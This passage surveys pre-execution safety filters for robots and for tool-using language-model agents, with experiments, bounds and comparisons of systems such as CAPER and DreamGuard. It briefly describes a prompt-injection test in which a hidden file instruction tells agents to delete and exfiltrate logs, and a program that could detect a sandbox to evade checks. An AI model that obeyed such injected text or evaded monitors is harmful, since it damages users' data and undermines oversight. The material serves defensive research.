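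The researchers then tested the filter on a physical robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled sweets. To get an unsafe primary controller, they trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A controller trained on good demonstrations spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter did not noticeably interfere with it.

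The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the classic bag, it intervened before the spill but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the dynamics model had no data on how they would move.

They also say their implementation has no formal safety assurance. The world model, the failure classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong, and nobody has worked out how their errors combine.

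### Safe forecasts of unsafe actions

A world model can forecast a safe outcome for a dangerous action because its training data contains no examples of the danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a rectangle. None of the training recordings show the car inside it. When the model forecasts the result of driving into the rectangle, the predicted car jumps to a safe position elsewhere.

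The search for a backup action can make this worse. It looks for the action with the highest V, so it may select an unfamiliar action wrongly forecast to be safe over one that is actually safe. Checking whether the predicted latent looks unusual is not enough, because the false prediction resembles an ordinary safe state.

Seo and colleagues instead test whether the model has enough data about the current latent and action together. They train several extra networks to predict the next latent from the same recordings, each starting from different random settings. The networks tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to disagree where there is little. The measure of disagreement is

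the uncertainty of the combined prediction − the average uncertainty of the separate predictions.

Suppose two networks predict whether a bag will spill. If both give a 50% chance, the combined prediction is also 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. Each separate prediction also has one bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives a 100% chance and the other gives 0%, the combined prediction is still 50%, but neither separate prediction has any uncertainty, so the disagreement is one bit.

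The filter counts a forecast as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The program therefore penalizes paths into unfamiliar situations as well as paths to known failures when it computes V. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using recordings that were not used to train the networks. This limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations, but not how many unfamiliar ones it accepts, because the designers have no examples of those.

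In one test, the car's recordings contained no failures, but the filter still identified 95% of the unsafe states. With a looser threshold it identified 43%, and a method that used latents but not actions identified 56%.

A harder simulation required a robot arm to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

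| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| With network disagreement | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| With disagreement and randomness combined | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

The filter that used disagreement failed a third less often than the plain latent filter but intervened far more often. The last version, which also treated random outcomes as unfamiliar, failed slightly less often but completed fewer tasks than the robot with no filter. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recordings of a physical robot knocking down a Jenga tower, and the filter with disagreement prevented more of the collapses than the plain one.

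A failure rate of 20% is still high. Low disagreement between the networks does not prove that a forecast is right, because they all learn from the same recordings and can share an error. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears later.

### When safe and unsafe cases share a latent

Better uncertainty estimates cannot restore information the encoder has discarded. Encoders often learn to keep whatever helps predict the next latent, which may not include information about an obstacle the robot has to avoid.

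Suppose an encoder maps two scenes to the same latent, but a certain push is safe in one and causes a collision in the other. A filter that takes only the latent and the action as input receives identical inputs in both scenes, so it must make the same decision. However much the filter is trained, it will either permit both pushes and miss a hazard, or refuse both and raise a false alarm.

Mootz and colleagues measure how cautious a latent makes a filter in this way. Their data consists of recorded transitions, each with a latent, an action and a label. The label is "hazard" if the backup controller could not have recovered after the action, and "safe" otherwise. Two camera images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so the researchers group transitions with similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell contains at least one hazard.

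For example, 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards might fall into four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards and together hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazards must refuse all three cells, including those 50 safe transitions. If it may accept 10% of the hazards, it can permit cell B, which contains two hazards, and refuse only 20 safe transitions.

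#### The bound on refusals

Mootz and colleagues prove that this holds for any data and any set of cells. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. If a filter makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard in the data, it must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1. It then also refuses all the safe transitions in those cells, so

share of safe transitions refused ≥ (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of all aⱼ).

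The right-hand side is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly the cells containing hazards reaches this minimum, so no higher bound is possible.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero even with a poor encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells. It does not bound the performance of a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell.

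### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze that also contains a block in a random position. The block appears only in the camera images. The filter checks five pushes at a time, and if it refuses them, the ball brakes. The designs use the safety labels at different points:

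- **Classifier only.** The world model learns without labels, and a classifier learns to predict hazards from its latent.
- **Joint training.** The labels also help train the world model, so the planner and the filter share a latent that should contain safety information.
- **Separate encoder.** The planner keeps the original world model, while the filter has its own encoder trained only on the labels.

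The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept 2% of hazards, and each accepted close to that share in testing. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter separates a pair if it accepts the action in the safe scene and refuses it in the hazardous one.

| Design | Overlap | Pairs separated | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
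|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Joint training | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The original world model's latent held almost no information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. Its filter still met the 2% target, because most hazards involved the walls, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The average miss rate can therefore be low even when the rate for one kind of hazard is much higher. Adding the labels to the world model's training changed little. The separate encoder kept the position of the block, and its filter refused about half as many safe actions.

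The difference also showed when the planner used the filters to reach goals. This table includes a reference filter that read the block's true position from the simulator:

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Classifier only | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
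| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The goal and stop figures cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach its goal, and the contact figures cover all 150. The separate encoder prevented most of the contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. About 7% of its episodes still ended in a contact, compared with 4% for the classifier-only filter and 1% for joint training. Those two filters may have had fewer contacts partly because they stopped the ball so often.

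The experiment covers one maze and one world model. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model discards, but not information the sensors never recorded, such as where the sweets are inside a closed part of the bag.

### Which guarantees survive

With a calibrated latent filter, designers can still limit the probability of accepting a hazard. Mootz and colleagues prove that a system in a recoverable state has a probability of at most δ, the chosen miss rate, of leaving the recoverable states in the next step. The designers must finish training the encoder and the classifier before they collect the calibration hazards. The backup controller must work from every recoverable state, and the hazards in service must resemble those used for calibration.

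The last condition is the hardest to meet. A small change can invalidate a forecast, as the stiffer M&M's bags did. Because a planner searches for promising actions instead of choosing at random, it may also repeatedly find hazardous ones that the filter scores as safe.

The limit applies to a single step and does not restrict how often the controller proposes hazards. In the maze data, 16.8% of random actions were hazards. If a filter misses 2% of them, a hazard gets through in about 0.34% of steps. Over 60 independent steps, the probability of at least one miss is about 18%. If the controller proposed a hazard in half the steps, the probability would be about 45%. The same filter therefore gives less protection to a controller that has learned to rely on it and proposes hazards more often.

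Calibrating one component does not calibrate the whole filter. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user show the robot a picture of a situation to avoid. They calibrate a threshold for how similar a latent must be to that picture to count as a failure. The filter then applies the same threshold to V, a learned estimate of how close the robot will come to failure. Agrawal and colleagues must assume that the errors in V are small, because calibrating V directly would require knowing which states are truly unsafe.

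Engineers can keep a stronger guarantee by giving the learned forecast a smaller role. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a world model only to rank proposed actions by their expected risk and progress. A fixed check, based on the robot's geometry, joint limits and stopping distance, decides which actions the robot may carry out. An error in the world model can lead to a poor choice among the permitted actions, but it cannot add an action to that set. If the check permits none of the proposals, the robot stops and may then back up, plan again or ask for human help.

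In 600 simulated episodes, this design succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the fixed check alone, and the rate of missed collisions fell from 21% to 14%. It also succeeded 3 points more often than ranking without the fixed check, but that difference could be due to chance. The guarantee covers only what the fixed model describes. The fixed check can keep an arm within its joint limits, but without a rule about spilling, it would let the robot empty a bag of sweets onto the table.

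## Agents that use software tools

A language-model agent works towards a goal by making tool calls. The model chooses a call, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next call. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) describe this loop in control-engineering terms, with the model as the primary controller, the tools and their data as the machine, and each tool call as a control action. A pre-execution check can sit between the model and the tools, as it does between a neural network and a robot's motors.

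### One deletion request

Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a 40-gigabyte folder. Physics supplies most of what a check needs for a car, but here somebody has to choose it:

- The state description might record whether the folder is inside the user's project, whether another copy exists and whether the user mentioned it.
- The forecast lists the files that would disappear and the programs that depend on them.
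- The failure set contains every state in which the last copy of a file that the user needs is gone.
- The backup might restore a snapshot of the disk, or stop and hand control to a person.

The check can then respond in the same four ways as for a machine:

| What the check finds | Response | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files that a program can recreate | Permit | The tool deletes the folder |
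| Old files with no other copy | Modify | The tool moves them to a folder that keeps them for 30 days |
| Files that the user may or may not need | Delay | A person decides |
| The only copy of current customer records | Block | The agent receives the reason and looks for something else to delete |

Moving the files keeps the state recoverable, but the disk stays full until the 30 days are over. If the agent asks a person instead, many people may approve without reading closely. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code.

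As with the car, the check has to run again after a delay, here because another program may have put new files in the folder. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) simulates several ways an agent's information about the system can be wrong, including old readings, updates that appear late and calls that time out after taking effect. An agent that repeats a payment after such a timeout may pay twice. Each condition in the simulator has a harmful and a harmless version, so a check that refused every call based on old information would raise false alarms.

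Recoverability matters here too. Deleting a backup copy loses no data while the original exists. But if disks can fail at any time, the deletion takes the system out of the safe set.

### A certificate computed from logs

Developers replace language models every few months, so a proof about one model soon becomes useless. Baheri and Wei instead use records of ordinary operation to certify a filter that limits the risk whichever model is used with it.

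They reduce the conversation so far to a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as "the agent has permission to write files". Each combination of answers is an abstract state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. The proof assumes that:

- the current abstract state and action contain everything in the history that affects the next state (the Markov assumption);
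- a system that enters the failure set stays there;
- HALT is available and safe in every other state;
- the tools respond in the same way whichever model makes the call;
- engineers have listed every possible next state for each state and action, though not the probabilities.

#### From records to a risk bound

The program estimates the probabilities from the logs and surrounds each estimate with a margin of error. For a state and action with n observations, the true probabilities may differ from the estimates by a total of at most

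β = √[(2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)].

Here k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that any of the margins is too small. Suppose an action led to harm in 1% of 4,000 observations, with k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 5%. Then β is 0.064. The worst case adds half of β to the observed probability of harm, which gives a risk of 4.2%. With 40,000 observations, the worst-case risk would be 2.0%.

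The agent's earlier results influence which calls it makes later, so the number of observations may be related to their outcomes. To keep the formula valid, engineers fix the number of observations, n, before looking at the logs, and the program uses exactly the first n. If there are fewer than n, it assigns probability 1 to the worst listed outcome.

The program then works backwards from the end of the task, as in the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation. Let V(s, k) be the worst-case probability of harm from state s with k calls left. It is 1 in the failure set and 0 after HALT. Elsewhere, V(s, 0) is 0 and

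V(s, k) = max over permitted a [ max over q of the sum over s′ of q(s′) V(s′, k − 1) ],

where q is any set of probabilities within the margin of error. The outer maximum picks the most dangerous permitted action, and the inner one picks the most dangerous probabilities that the data allow. With confidence 1 − δ, no model behind the filter can exceed this risk. The bound covers the whole task, so it avoids the problem of small risks adding up.

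#### Removing actions

The program starts building the filter by permitting every action in every state. If the risk bound exceeds the budget, it removes one action from one state and recalculates the bound. To choose the action, it first looks for a single removal that would meet the budget. If there is none, it picks the removal that reduces risk most relative to how often a competent agent would use that action. It also prefers removals that leave some route to the goal.

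The process always ends with a certified filter, because a filter that permits only HALT has zero risk. Baheri and Wei do not claim that the result is the least restrictive filter possible.

#### Two experiments on a grid

The first two experiments involved no software tools. A simulated agent had 16 moves to cross a 7-by-7 grid without entering the central block of nine squares, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. The researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could check the certificate exactly.

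With 12,000 logged runs and a 10% risk budget, the filter had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. A controller built to reach the forbidden block did so in 1.0% of 40,000 runs. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the budget.

However, this caution led the filter to forbid 50.5% of the state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the program could have used all the observations.

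#### Language models in a sandbox

The other main tests used a file-system sandbox that the researchers designed. It had four predicates and six actions: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT. The task was to change a production file after getting confirmation. An agent could cause harm by gaining write access too early and then changing or deleting files, or by deleting files and then sending data out.

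The 4,000 logged runs came from a competent scripted agent that never did either. The researchers built several filters from these logs and tested each against a controller that tried to cause harm:

| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by hostile controller | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
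| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first filter gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked them because the engineers had listed harm as a possible outcome, so the result depends on that list as well as on the statistics. A certified risk of zero also suggests that the filter simply blocked every action that had harm listed as a possible outcome, as an ordinary shield would.

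The researchers then put six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of small open-weights models, behind the same filter without rebuilding it. Each version, and the scripted agent, ran 150 times. In 39 of those runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out, an attack called prompt injection. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, and the fourth refusal in a row triggered HALT. These are the results for the three model sizes at their most predictable setting:

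| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe runs without / with filter | Successful runs without / with filter | Blocked proposals per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.7% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion | 78.7% / 0% | 3.3% / 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 20.7% / 0% | 55.3% / 55.3% | 6.5 |

None of the 1,050 filtered runs ended in harm. The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the filter because, after a refusal, it went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model kept proposing a forbidden call until it halted.

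The models were real, but the setting was much simpler than ordinary tool use. Each model replied with only the name of a tool, so it could not choose a file path or write a command.

#### Testing the predicates

A missing predicate can invalidate the certificate. The researchers checked for missing predicates by testing whether the next state still depended on the previous one, given the current state and action. They found no such dependence in the sandbox. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, 4 of the 7 state-action pairs with enough data failed the test.

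The test covers only one kind of dependence and only actions in the logs, so passing it does not prove that the predicates are sufficient. Engineers can allow for a stated amount of remaining dependence, η, by adding up to Tη/2 to the bound for a task of T calls. With ten calls and η = 0.01, this adds 5 percentage points, the entire risk budget in the sandbox experiment.

### Running a command before approving it

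Many existing filters compare a command's text with forbidden patterns, or ask a language model to judge it, without forecasting the command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. The command "make clean" runs instructions stored in a project file. In one of the paper's examples it deletes temporary build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. A filter that reads only the command receives the same input in both cases.

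Their system, CAPER, finds out what a command does by running it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's files and has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records changed files, attempted connections and reads of sensitive data.
3. A separate language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

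In one test, a database update also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and CAPER blocked the command. The agent then copied the database and ran only the part of the update it needed.

Wu and colleagues used 682 tasks from *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding requests that can cause harm if an agent carries them out carelessly. They also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file. Each of these has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table compares CAPER with the text-based filter in Claude Code:

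| Approval method | Harm, SABER | Safely completed, SABER | Harm, hidden-damage tasks | Safely completed, hidden-damage tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER prevented about two thirds of the harm on SABER, but the agent safely completed 9 percentage points fewer tasks than it did without approval. Auto Mode ran with different surrounding software, which could affect the comparison. When the researchers replaced Auto Mode's filter with CAPER and kept everything else the same, the harm rate on the hidden-damage tasks dropped to 6.9%, compared with 62.7% for Auto Mode. On SABER the improvement was smaller, with a harm rate of 10.0% instead of 14.8%.

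The approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same model took without the report. Running the command in the sandbox added about half a second if CAPER allowed the command and 1.5 seconds if CAPER blocked it.

The approving model raised far fewer false alarms when it observed a command's effects than when it had to predict them. When it predicted the effects from the command and the files that command used, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

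### Predicting effects without running the command

A dry run in a sandbox cannot show the full effect of a payment or an email, because the important effects happen outside the sandbox. Other systems predict these effects instead.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the immediate and long-term effects of an action and compare them with written policies. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to revise its action and plan. On a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the share of runs that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99%, and the share that succeeded rose from 22% to 35%. Average latency nearly tripled.

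Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use a small learned world model that updates a summary of the agent's actions after each step. It takes about 25 milliseconds per call and can pass, hold or block an action. The designers set its thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs, which limits false alarms. (Mootz and colleagues calibrated on hazards, which limits missed detections.)

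On held-out runs from its training benchmark, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and interrupted 3.7% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs, with false-alarm rates of 10% to 29%, so the calibration did not transfer reliably. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, it had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task utility.

Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred and got much worse results than its designers had reported. On the benchmark used to train DreamGuard, SafePred caught 37% of unsafe runs, interrupted 44% of safe ones and took 7.7 seconds per call. The two groups used different tasks, and each found that its own system performed best.

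#### An independent test

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the general approach with four language models. On digital office tasks, requiring a check of each eligible action raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell by up to 8 points for three models, and the agents used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one model and fell for the other three.

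The safety score did not always depend on good predictions. With one model, inverting the predictions raised the safety score from 85 to 90 but lowered task completion from 82 to 14. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion rate.

Replacing the predictions with observed results from a sandbox did not help that model either. Its safety score was 84.7, and violations still occurred later in the task. But in Wu and colleagues' hidden-damage tasks, a single command does the damage, which may be why observing its effects was enough.

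### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Software has an advantage over a physical machine because a snapshot can return a container to exactly its earlier state, while no backup controller can undo a physical crash. But something has to trigger the rollback. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) restores the earlier state if a command fails to execute, which would miss a command that deletes the wrong folder but runs without error.

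Letting the agent decide whether to undo its changes is also risky. Wu and colleagues tested a system that shows the agent its changes and lets it undo them. In the 102 tasks with hidden damage, the agent undid changes in 66 runs. Of the other 36 runs, 33 ended in harm.

Rollback also cannot undo effects outside the sandbox. *Cordon* (2026) extends it by holding external effects, such as outgoing messages, until the system commits a whole group of steps. This cannot work if the agent needs a reply to a message before it can continue.

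The other differences make checking harder:

- **There is no agreed state.** Position and speed are enough to predict the car's motion, but no standard list of facts predicts what a computer system will do next. A script, a password or another user's work may matter, and the designers may have left it out.
- **Nothing limits the change in one step.** The car's speed can change by only 0.1 metres per second in a cycle, so a checker can intervene near the edge of the safe set. One delete command can remove a single file or everything on the disk. Designers can impose limits, such as a maximum payment, but an agent could split a large payment into many small ones unless the limit covers the whole task.
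- **Halting may do harm.** Suppose an agent switches off a firewall to update it and the check then blocks the next command. Stopping there leaves the network exposed, which violates Baheri and Wei's assumption that HALT is always safe.

The firewall problem is like that of an aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air. The check would have to treat "firewall off" as a state that needs a recovery plan and permit the first command only if a tested script could switch the firewall back on.

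#### Narrow domains

Defenders of the approach can reply that engineers only have to model the system the agent can act on, which they can keep small by giving it a few tools, restricting its permissions and running it in a sandbox where stopping is harmless. An agent that issues refunds, for example, might only need to look up an order, propose an amount and pay up to a fixed limit. Its possible states and outcomes would be few enough to list, and the certificate would remain valid after a change of model as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stayed the same.

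This reply is convincing for such agents, but it is hard to extend to an agent that can run any command. Four predicates give 16 abstract states, while 20 give more than a million, and the logs would have to cover the states that matter. The "make clean" example shows that the same type of call can have completely different effects. CAPER can handle that command by observing what it does, but CAPER relies on a language model's judgement of one run and provides no bound on the risk. A program could also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside, and Wu and colleagues did not test CAPER against such attacks.
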